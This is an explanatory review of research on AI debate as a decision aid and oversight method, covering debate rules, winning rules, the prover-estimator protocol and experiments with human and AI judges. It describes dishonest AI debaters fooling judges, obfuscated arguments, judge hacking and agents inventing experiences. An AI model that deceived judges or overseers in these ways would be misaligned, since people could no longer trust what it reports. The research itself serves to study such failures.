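An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), reports on 48 people in 12 groups. AI counterarguments raised average satisfaction with the outcome from 5.31 to 5.89 out of seven, with no significant change in workload or in how safe people felt. The later paper has the same result, but the two probably describe some of the same sessions, so it would be unwise to count them as independent evidence. The juniors' average safety score with counterarguments is 4.08 in both papers, with the same spread. Their scores without AI differ (3.67 in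 the earlier paper and 4.25 in the later one), but the later figure covers all 24 groups.

The results are more encouraging for groups whose members each know different things. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings across ten attributes. All three members saw four of the attributes, and each also saw two that the others could not.

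Candidate A was the right choice, with four exceptional ratings against three each for B and C. But only one of A's four was for an attribute that every member saw, and C rated highest on those shared attributes. Each member's own information favored a different candidate. A group could therefore reject the best option because nobody had combined the information in its favor.

GPT-5 followed the chat in two-thirds of the groups. Its input included members' messages but not the ratings or which candidate was best. After new messages, it scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or acting as devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote a message of that type. As devil's advocate, it had to name the group's current favourite and give strong reasons for a rival candidate in under 75 words.

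All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with the model and 32.6% of those without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Participants reported no significant difference in workload.

Córdova and colleagues did not test the interventions separately, so it is hard to say how much of this improvement came from arguing for a rival. Nearly everyone with AI support saw a summary, while 56% of participants in the private version and 76% in the group version saw a devil's advocate message. Also, a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate. Some groups may have needed help agreeing more than help finding the best candidate.

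In both experiments, the options were listed from the start. A model that argues for a neglected option can help it get fairer consideration, but neither study tested whether a model can find an option that nobody has considered.

### ChoiceMates and unfamiliar choices

Someone buying a first camera may not know what the options are, or even what to look for. *ChoiceMates* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2023), presented at the 2026 conference on Intelligent User Interfaces, introduces a system for such decisions. The user describes what they need, and three to six AI agents appear, each with a short description, a set of priorities and one product it chose. A "professional photographer" might favour a Canon for its image quality and durability, while a "hobbyist" prefers a lighter Sony.

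The user can question all or some of the agents, ask for new ones, or tell the agents to "debate each other". The system highlights the products and criteria that come up, and the user can save the ones that matter. The agents take these preferences into account if the user wants.

One model, a version of GPT-4, plays every agent. It chooses the products before the system searches the web for information about each one. Park and colleagues chose this order so that search results would not narrow the range of agents. The drawback is that the search can correct a claim about a camera but cannot add a camera that the model left out.

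The ChoiceMates study had just 12 participants. Each chose a pair of climbing shoes, a fabric shaver and a robot vacuum cleaner, using ChoiceMates for one product, the open web (including tools such as ChatGPT) for another, and a chatbot that coordinates several agents for the third. They had up to 20 minutes for each product.

People rated the quality of their decision at 6.33 out of seven with ChoiceMates, 5.08 with the web and 4.67 with the other chatbot. Only the difference between ChoiceMates and the other chatbot was statistically significant. People were also more confident in their decision with ChoiceMates than with the web. Seven of the 12 said they could discover the most diverse information with ChoiceMates, and four chose the web. But participants did not save significantly more options and criteria with ChoiceMates, and we can't tell from these ratings whether they overlooked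 a better product.

One participant heard an agent repeatedly praise its product for being portable, and began asking whether the other products were portable too. This suggests a benefit that the ratings don't capture: an advocate can contribute a criterion as well as an option. The criterion stays useful even if the advocate's option loses.

Only eight of the agents' 439 messages contained a detectable factual mistake, but mistakes tended to persist once they had entered a conversation. The design also leads agents to claim experiences they never had, as when a "hobbyist" who has never held a camera says that one has been great for them. An opponent in a debate has no way to answer such a claim, so an organiser who borrows this method should keep the agents' priorities and leave out their life stories.

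### Checks before the debate starts

The list should normally include doing nothing. A devil's advocate who attacks a plan without proposing another is in effect arguing for keeping things as they are, but nobody then has to defend that choice or state its drawbacks. If the bakery keeps its single shop, it saves the rent on a second one but may lose customers to a competitor. Someone should have to argue for that option and answer objections to it. Deciding later is different from doing nothing and should be listed separately if useful information is about to arrive.

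Near-duplicate options should be removed from the list. If a traveller's list has three beach resorts and one mountain village, beaches get three advocates, and every extra option adds to the number of debates. Software can help find them. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a checker that measures how similar sentences are by turning each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They designed it to stop an AI critic from repeating itself, but the same method could flag similar options for a person to review.

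The decision-maker should have the final say on whether to merge two options, because similar wording can hide an important difference. "Bali in January" and "Bali in July" differ by one word, but the weather may be quite different. It is reasonable to merge two options if no fact that might plausibly come up would make the decision-maker prefer one to the other.

Finally, the proposals should come from more than one source. Six agents running on one model can sound like six people and still share a gap in knowledge. Using different models helps, but in Shu's panel different models quickly came to agree once they read one another's answers, so each should propose its options before it sees the rest. Different models may also have learned from much the same text, so giving them different material, such as customer complaints for one and the accounts for another, may widen the list more than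 changing the models does. Asking the people the decision will affect may also do this.

Once the list is complete, every debater should receive all the material. The hiring groups did better when members shared what they knew, but a debater has a strong incentive to withhold a damaging fact about its own option if no other debater knows it.

An organiser can also check the list for missing options with little effort by describing the goal, without the options, to a person or model that hasn't taken part in the discussion. If the answer includes a sensible option that isn't on the list, it is too early to start the debate.

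## Setting the rules of argument and of winning

Once the options are set, the organiser has to decide how the debaters will argue and what counts as winning. These rules can change the result. For example, if each debater gets one turn, a traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali will hear the best single reason for each, but might choose differently after hearing five reasons for each.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied such effects with a simple mathematical model. In the model, the right answer to a question depends on several facts. Both debaters know all of them, and each reveals one fact per turn for a fixed number of turns. The judge starts with a rough idea of how likely each fact is, updates correctly after every turn, and ends with an estimate of the answer. But the judge treats the facts as if they had come up by chance, although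 the debaters picked them to win. Real judges reason less well than this, so it makes sense to guard against any problem that appears even in the model.

### Who defends which option

If the debaters choose their own sides, their choices are informative. In Kovařík and Carey's model, they choose at the same time and score higher the closer their answer is to the judge's final estimate. Each does best by naming an answer that the judge could reach after a well-argued debate. So if two good debaters both choose Bali, the traveller has evidence, before they argue, that a good debate could favour Bali.

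Assigning sides ensures that someone argues for Alaska too, but the stronger debater may then win with the weaker option. Drawing lots for sides stops the organiser from giving a favourite option the better debater, but that option may still get the better debater by chance. Holding the debate twice, with the sides swapped, is safer. If Bali wins both times, the debaters' skill probably doesn't explain the result, but if the same debater wins both times, the traveller has mostly learned who argues better.

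Before assigning sides, the organiser can also ask each debater privately which option it would choose. The judge should see the answers only after deciding, because Benk and Miller found that people require less evidence once they have seen a recommendation.

Only one debater should be able to win, regardless of which answer each defends. Kovařík and Carey warn that if both debaters earn a reward whenever both answers look good, each has a reason not to point out flaws in the other's answer.

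### Turns and the last word

When debaters speak in turn, each can answer what the other has just said. The traveller learned about the expedited passport service only because Bob could reply to Alice. But the debater who speaks last can make a bold claim knowing that nobody can answer it.

Kovařík and Carey suggest drawing lots for the speaking order or having both sides speak at once. A random order is fair to the debaters, but it does little to help a traveller who holds a single debate, because one side still gets the last word. Simultaneous statements remove that advantage, but replies come a round late and neither side can answer the other's final statement. A reasonable compromise is simultaneous opening statements, then alternating replies, then closing statements with no new claims. The judge will have to enforce that ban, because software can't reliably tell a new claim from a reworded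 old one.

Speaking first can help too, since people may anchor on the first description they hear. An organiser can check for both effects by running the debate in each order. Suppose that judges are 70% confident in Bali when Bali's debater speaks last, and 30% confident in Bali when Alaska's does. Whatever the right figure is, at least one of these is off by 20 percentage points or more. Kovařík and Carey suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a debate is probably far from tracking the truth if reversing the order makes a significant difference. The check requires a second judge, because someone who has already heard the debate can't judge it afresh.

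The effect is most extreme when every new fact reverses which answer seems right, as in the exchange about passports. In the model, the judge can then be very confident after each turn and still switch sides after the next. This problem is visible in a record of the judge's opinion after every turn, but not in the judge's final confidence.

### How many turns

In Kovařík and Carey's model, the true answer wins if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, because an honest debater can then present all the facts alone, whatever the opponent does. If each debater is one turn short, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

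A shortage of turns puts options that need several things to go right at the greatest disadvantage. Suppose a second bakery shop will succeed only if five conditions hold, including low rent and a good manager, and all five do hold. The owner, who is judging the debate, starts by treating each condition as a coin toss and so estimates the chance of success at 1 in 32. In four turns, the debater for the shop can establish four of the conditions, which raises the estimate to 50%. The debater against the shop doesn't have to refute anything and can spend all four turns on something else.

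A debater can also use up the opponent's turns. Alice's point about the passport sounded decisive, and Bob had to use a turn to explain why it wasn't. If Alice has more objections of this kind than Bob has turns, she can win even though he has a good answer to each one.

The number of turns can change who wins even when nobody stalls and the considerations simply add up. Kovařík and Carey think adding them up is often a reasonable approximation, for example when choosing a car. They measure each fact by its weight of evidence, as in Le and colleagues' experiment on house prices. Suppose car A has one advantage with a weight of 3 and four with a weight of 1 each, while car B has two with a weight of 2.5 each. Each debater presents one advantage per turn, starting with the strongest. B leads 5 to 4 after two turns each, but A leads 6 to 5 after four and would win 7 to 5 if the debaters presented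 every advantage.

The judge gets the two-turn debate wrong because A's debater still has three points to make and B's has none. Changing the order of speakers would not expose the mistake, because B wins either way. An organiser can avoid this problem by asking each debater beforehand for a one-line list of its points and allowing enough turns for the longer list. The judge can still stop early if the lead is larger than the most the trailing debater could gain. For example, if the trailing debater has three turns left and its latest point had a weight of 1, it can gain at most 3, so the judge can stop if the lead is more than 3. This stopping rule works only if debaters present their strongest points first.

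Debaters need fewer turns when some facts matter much less than others. In one version of the model, each fact can matter at most half as much as the one before it. If each debater gets 16 turns, the judge's error is at most a sixteenth of the largest possible error, even though each turn reveals only part of a fact.

### Word limits, quotations and questions

A word limit stops a debater from making ten claims in one turn when the opponent has room to answer only two. It also discourages padding, which Liu and colleagues found can sway judges. But a tight limit, like a shortage of turns, hurts complex options, since a plan with five conditions takes longer to defend than a plan with one. Allowing one main claim per turn, with enough words to support it, seems better than a very low limit.

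Requiring debaters to quote from documents the judge can open guards against invented evidence. Software can check that the quoted words appear in the document, and the judge can look up anything the debaters dispute. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the judge can check only one fact per debate, but that is enough to deter lying. The opponent points out the lie, the judge checks it, and the liar is penalised. This works only if the opponent recognises the lie, which is another reason to give both debaters the same material.

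An accurate quotation can still mislead. For example, a debater might quote a guidebook as saying that rain is rare in Bali, when the sentence comes from a chapter about July and the traveller is going in January. The opponent should therefore be free to quote the surrounding sentences without having them count towards its word limit. Quotations can also contain information that the judge or later readers shouldn't see. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters can leak information through the transcript.

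The penalty for a false claim depends on the purpose of the debate. In training, it makes sense for a debater who lies to lose immediately. In a decision, that rule would count the debater's mistake against the option it is defending. For example, Bali is no worse a destination because its debater invented a hotel price. The judge can instead strike out the claim, without giving the debater another turn to replace it.

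Letting the judge ask questions makes it harder for debaters to be vague. If Bali's debater says that Bali is cheap, the traveller can ask whether that includes the flight. Otherwise the debater can wait to see which meaning is easier to defend. The debaters also learn from the questions what the traveller cares about. That is useful if the traveller hates hot weather, which the debaters couldn't have known, but it also makes it easier for them to say what the traveller wants to hear. Asking both sides the same question at least gives neither an advantage.

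Debaters can also question each other. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a form of cross-examination developed at OpenAI in 2019. A debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent and may quote the answer. The earlier copy has no access to the later argument, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

### A winning rule announced in advance

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies debates in which two well-informed agents argue for two courses of action, and each cares only about winning. The judge knows less than they do but can check what they submit. In the debates discussed so far, the judge was free to decide who made the better case. Here, the judge publicly commits before the debate to a rule that determines the winner, or each side's chance of winning, for every possible pair of submissions.

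In their main example, a politician is considering a higher minimum wage. The politician wants to know whether past increases were more often followed by higher or lower productivity, but has no time to study them all. Two economists, one for the increase and one against it, know every case. The politician believes that there are 40 relevant cases, of which 32 support one economist and eight support the other, but doesn't know which economist the 32 support.

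Each economist must submit four supporting cases. The politician checks all eight, and an economist who submits a false one loses at once. Both economists can always find four cases, whichever of them is right, so having four on each side doesn't show the politician who is right.

But the economist with 32 cases has far more choice about which four to submit. The number of ways to choose four cases from 32 is

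(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960

and the number of ways to choose four from eight is

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70.

The politician can use this difference by ranking all possible submissions at random, announcing the ranking, and promising that the higher-ranked submission will win. It's like a raffle in which one economist holds 35,960 tickets and the other holds 70. Each submits their highest-ranked set of four. Every one of the 36,030 possible submissions is equally likely to rank highest, so the weaker side wins with a probability of

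70 / (35,960 + 70) ≈ 0.0019,

or about 0.2%. Heckett and Conitzer don't print this figure, but it follows from their general formula for random rankings, which divides the number of submissions open to the side that should lose by the total for both sides. They illustrate the formula with 100 submissions against 10,000, which gives 1 in 101, and note that it also covers debates like the one about wages.

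The politician has to set the ranking before the economists submit their cases. Otherwise the economists couldn't choose their cases to suit it, and each would win half the time. The ranking can have nothing to do with the decision. Heckett and Conitzer suggest that the politician could favour countries with seven letters in their names. A case from Germany would then beat one from France, and the economist with more cases is more likely to have one from Germany.

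The formula also shows why it is worth asking for several cases:

| Cases each side submits | Choices with 32 cases | Choices with 8 cases | Chance that the weaker side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.2% |

A politician with time to check 18 cases could just ask each economist for nine, which the weaker side doesn't have.

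Heckett and Conitzer also found a more accurate rule for economists who know each other's cases. For each side, the politician highlights about 0.45% of the possible submissions at random. A highlighted submission beats an ordinary one, and the politician decides in advance, at random, which side wins for each pair of highlighted submissions. On average, the stronger side has 162 highlighted submissions and the weaker side 0.3, so the weaker side usually has none. If it does have one, the stronger side can almost always find one that beats it. The weaker side then wins at most 0.0035% of the time.

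### What the winning rule assumes

The judge must be able to verify the evidence. A past wage increase can be verified, but "Bali is more relaxing" can't, and much of the argument about a holiday consists of claims like this.

The judge must also keep to the rule. Once the eight cases are in, the politician may find the losing economist's cases more persuasive and feel foolish about counting letters. But if the economists expect the politician to abandon the rule, they will submit their most persuasive cases, and the result will no longer depend on how many cases they had to choose from. A public official might find it especially hard to defend a decision made by counting letters. Heckett and Conitzer assume that the judge can commit to any rule and leave weaker forms of commitment to future work.

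Finally, the option with more evidence must be the better one, which holds only if the cases matter about equally. Suppose a family is considering buying a house beside a river. Over the past 40 years, the ground floor stayed dry in 32 and flooded in eight. The debater for buying has 32 cases and the debater against has eight, so under the random ranking the family buys the house 99.8% of the time. But a house that floods one year in five is a bad purchase for most families, so the eight wet years should outweigh the 32 dry ones.

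The rule is also much less reliable when the evidence is closely balanced. With 21 cases against 19, the weaker side wins about 39% of the time. If the number of cases accurately measures how good the options are, these errors matter less because the two options are nearly equal.

Heckett and Conitzer prove that a computer can calculate how often a given rule picks the wrong side in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description. But deciding whether there is a rule that never picks the wrong side is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. A judge can still find a good rule, as the wage example shows, but describing that rule in full would take a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to describe such rules briefly, and when debaters would respond well to a brief description.

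The judge's error also depends on whether the debaters know what evidence the other has. It can shrink very fast as the better side's advantage grows if both know, but may shrink only in proportion if they don't. If the right side has *m* possible submissions and the wrong side has *n*, there are debates in which every rule fails with probability at least *n*/2*m*. These results are all mathematical, so it is not yet known whether people or AI systems would exploit the rules as well as the economists in the example do.

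### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the wage debate, the politician can check each case separately, but many arguments are too long for that. A debater might break a claim into parts, let the opponent challenge one, break that part into smaller parts, and continue until the judge can check what is left. A dishonest debater exploits this process with an obfuscated argument.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano improved the rules to deal with several weaknesses, but they had no fix for another: a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

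Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers below it into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he doesn't know which. If he picks a range, she divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim. He will almost certainly end up challenging something true.

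Business plans can have the same problem. A consultant might use a spreadsheet with 200 assumptions to show that the new bakery shop will pay for itself in a year. The owner's accountant is sure this is far too good to be true, but would lose under ordinary debate rules because they can't say which assumptions are wrong.

Requiring the consultant to justify every step in full would prevent this, but the justification can be far too long to produce, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains for AI systems. This is why debate designers break problems into parts.

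### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to let the second debater express doubt without having to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, makes a claim and defends it. The second, the estimator, only gives probabilities. In simplified form, the debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim at issue.
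2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few sub-claims that together would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains and the estimator loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
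5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. At the end, a human judges a claim that is simple enough to check, and the debaters settle up on the estimator's last probability.

Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, of which one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same again, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover gains almost nothing, because it can exploit the estimator's mistakes only if it knows where they are. An honest prover that knows the answers can find any serious mistake and gain from it.

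The guarantee for honest provers depends on stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't make a large difference to the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. Even if a sixth of all the studies had critical flaws, at least half would still support the drug. This argument is stable, with a ρ of 4. For a plan that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of failure at each step could add up to certain failure.

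The estimator can defeat an unstable argument, even a correct one, by giving slightly low probabilities to many sub-claims. The prover then loses unless it finds a more stable argument for the same conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept rejecting some correct arguments as the safer mistake, since the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from false ones. This is reasonable when the alternative to a new plan is to continue safely as before, but less so when every option is risky, because the protocol will tend to reject plans with many essential steps, and one of those may be the best available.

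The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each round, so each round can include only a few. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, which makes it more useful for training a model than for making one decision. The paper is purely theoretical, and its main theorem originally contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

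The protocol tests one claim, and neither side argues for a rival, so comparing two options would take at least two debates. But an organiser can borrow parts of it for an ordinary debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the debaters different roles and asking for explicit estimates of uncertainty. In the bakery example, the accountant could give each main assumption a probability, say 95% for the price of flour and 50% for the number of customers. The consultant would then have to bring better evidence about customers, even though the accountant can't show that the customer figure is wrong.

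## How well judges choose after a debate

Good debate rules are worth the effort only if judges choose better after a debate than without one. Researchers usually test this with questions that have one right and one wrong answer. After each debate, they ask the judges to pick an answer, then count how many chose correctly.

### What a fair test compares

Suppose 70% of judges are right after a debate. If 80% would have been right without it, the debate made their choices worse. An experimenter can estimate how many would have been right without the debate by asking the judges for an answer beforehand, or by giving the same question to other judges who get no help. Asking beforehand also shows which judges changed their minds and in which direction.

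Neither method shows whether two debaters are better than one adviser. Experimenters test this by comparing debate with consultancy, but a consultant who argues for a wrong answer half the time is easy to outperform. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. They also tested open consultancy, a fairer version in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself give.

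When the answer is in a document, the judge could also read the document. The AI judges that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested were most accurate when they read the article themselves, so a traveller who has time to read the guidebook should probably do that first.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The first experiments with people were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns, but the debates did not make judges significantly more accurate.

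Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with longer debates and more skilled debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. Each question was about a science fiction story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges almost always started close to 50–50. They chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

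The judges gave probabilities instead of just picking a side, and Michael and colleagues scored them with this formula:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability that the judge finally assigned to the right answer, and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who assigns 50% to the right answer and requests no extra rounds scores −1. A judge who assigns it 90% after two extra rounds scores about −0.25, but one who assigns it 1% scores below −6.6.

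The average score for debates was −0.89, only slightly better than a judge would get by answering 50% without any extra rounds. A judge who said 84% every time and was right 84% of the time would have averaged about −0.63 before the penalty for extra rounds. The real judges were often overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

Some of the judges' mistakes look easy to prevent. In a third of the debates they got wrong, judges had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could answer the argument that persuaded them. An organiser can require one more round in both situations. In 46% of the wrong judgments, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which is harder to fix.

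When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges 78% accurate after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, but dishonest GPT-4 consultants did so only 13% of the time. Tests with an unskilled adviser may therefore make consultancy look safer than it would be with a skilled one.

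Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debates between AIs helped judges choose correct answers about similar stories. The debaters produced 16 versions of an argument and used the most persuasive. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy and outperformed AI judges in every format. Letting the judge ask questions didn't raise accuracy.

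Debate can look unusually useful when a text is hidden from the judge, because the debaters can quote decisive evidence that the judge could not have found. Someone choosing a holiday can usually look up the same websites as the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, some with a hidden article and others, such as mathematics and logic problems, where the judge saw everything. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on both kinds. Compared with answering alone, debate helped all but the weakest judge when an article was hidden, but its effect ranged from a small gain to a loss when the judge saw everything. Cutting the debates from three turns to one made no significant difference.

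Debate did not make judges more accurate overall than open consultancy, the comparison closest to the choice between a debate and a recommendation. When the AI system had picked a wrong answer, judges noticed far more often if an opponent argued against it. But they also rejected more of its correct answers, and it was correct most of the time. Overall, judges were more accurate with open consultancy on questions with hidden articles. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with the consultant.

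### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have opinions, as they rarely do about an obscure science fiction story. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

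Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds. They cited sources, and the judge could question either of them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, who finished 15.2 points ahead of their counterparts in consultancy. The sceptics' lead was 4.7 points and could be due to chance. The leads differed because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised sceptical judges' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%.

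Their results also give an idea of how well a better adviser might have done. Combining their figures for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge, judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right, and about 37% of the time when the consultant was wrong. An adviser who is right 70% of the time would then produce the same accuracy as a debate:

0.70 × 84% + 0.30 × 37% ≈ 70%

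So on these claims, a reliable adviser might well beat a debate. The true break-even point is probably somewhat above 70%, because a real adviser makes its mistakes on the hardest questions, where the judge is least able to catch them. The break-even point could also shift if people knew the adviser's record and trusted it more.

Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Judges' confidence was also closer to their accuracy after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after a consultancy. The debate score is clearly better than the consultancy score, but only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%.

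Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so their results for human judges cover only COVID-19. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges that played a person with particular demographics and beliefs were 78.5% accurate after a debate. The same model was 69.8% accurate without a persona, which is odd because a persona adds no medical knowledge.

### Claims about unfamiliar science

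Carro and colleagues, by contrast, chose subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror molecules. Each of the 507 people judged only one debate, rather than several as in most earlier experiments, so nothing they learned in one session could affect another. About half began with a false general belief about the subject, for instance that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

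Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that was not statistically significant.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the two groups started with different scores. The debate group began well below 50%, the score expected from tossing a coin, so it had more room to improve. It finished 8.9 points ahead of the consultancy group, but chance could easily produce a gap that size with so few people. Its final score of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing, since 92 coin tosses would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

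Two further groups in the experiment read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. With these groups included, the accuracy of all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight people changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and 25 changed from right to wrong. Carro and colleagues don't report these totals, which are calculated here from their figures for each group. The debates therefore seem to have helped, but by about 10 percentage points instead of 16.

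People who questioned a consultant changed their minds more often, but about as many moved away from the truth as towards it, so they became no more accurate overall. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 for people who read a debate.

| Human judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50%, then 84% | about 50%, then 74% |
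| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, first debate group | 41.3%, then 57.6% | 51.25%, then 48.75% |

Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a related one. For example, they might read about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because the 58.4% is almost the same as the accuracy of people who answered the question under debate. But the data are compatible with a difference between the two groups of more than 10 percentage points in either direction, so it is too early to assume that a good debate about one question helps people answer a related one.

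### Panels of judges

Using several judges might reduce the mistakes that single judges make. Carro and colleagues put together 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it.

Weighted voting, which adds up the judges' confidence in each answer, did slightly better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. For example, if two judges favour Alaska with confidence of 40 and 45 and a third favours Bali with 95, Bali wins by 95 to 85. However, the final difference between the two methods is only two groups out of 72, so there is little reason yet to prefer one.

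Simple probability accounts for most of this. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

This gives 62.8% for judges who are right 58.6% of the time, as the 324 people were after a debate. The groups' actual accuracy was almost exactly that. Before the debate, the people were right 48.5% of the time, for which it gives 47.8%, slightly worse than a single judge. Voting moves accuracy further from 50%, so part of the 19-point improvement comes from groups that started below 50%.

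The formula fails if the judges share a weakness. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. If padding impresses all three members of a panel, their unanimous vote for the padded argument is no more reliable than one vote. A family choosing a holiday may have this problem, since its members have often heard the same stories about the same places.

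Discussing the debate did not clearly make judges more accurate. Judges who discussed it with other people were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Those who each discussed it with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1% on average, which could be chance. The hiring groups that Córdova and colleagues studied had more to gain from discussion because each member knew something the others did not, whereas these judges had all read the same debate. A panel should therefore record its votes before anyone speaks, and hold a discussion only if its members have different information.

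### AI models as judges

AI judges are much cheaper than human ones, and Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from them. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues point out that the models probably knew many of the facts already. The models could therefore learn little from a debate but could still be misled by it. A person reading about mirror molecules for the first time has more to learn, so an organiser who tests a debate format on AI judges cannot assume that people will respond in the same way.

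Larger panels didn't reliably help either. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to start from different beliefs, became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. When a copy was in the minority after a debate, it was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Seven judges running on a mixture of models improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. But Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personas, so it isn't clear whether the mixture of models or the personas mattered.

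*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains more specifically when debate helps an AI judge. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which no model had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong.

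Adding the critic raised the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points in three of the five combinations of models tested, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check what the critic claimed. In one of the failures, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from between 67% and 82% without a critic to between 16% and 31% with one, because the judge mostly summarised what it had read. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but both conditions make sense for people too. An accountant's objections to a bakery's plan are useful if the accountant spots bad plans better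 than the owner does and the owner checks the figures.

An organiser can test both conditions on past decisions whose results are known. If the debaters can't tell good decisions from bad ones any better than the judge can, a debate is unlikely to add much.

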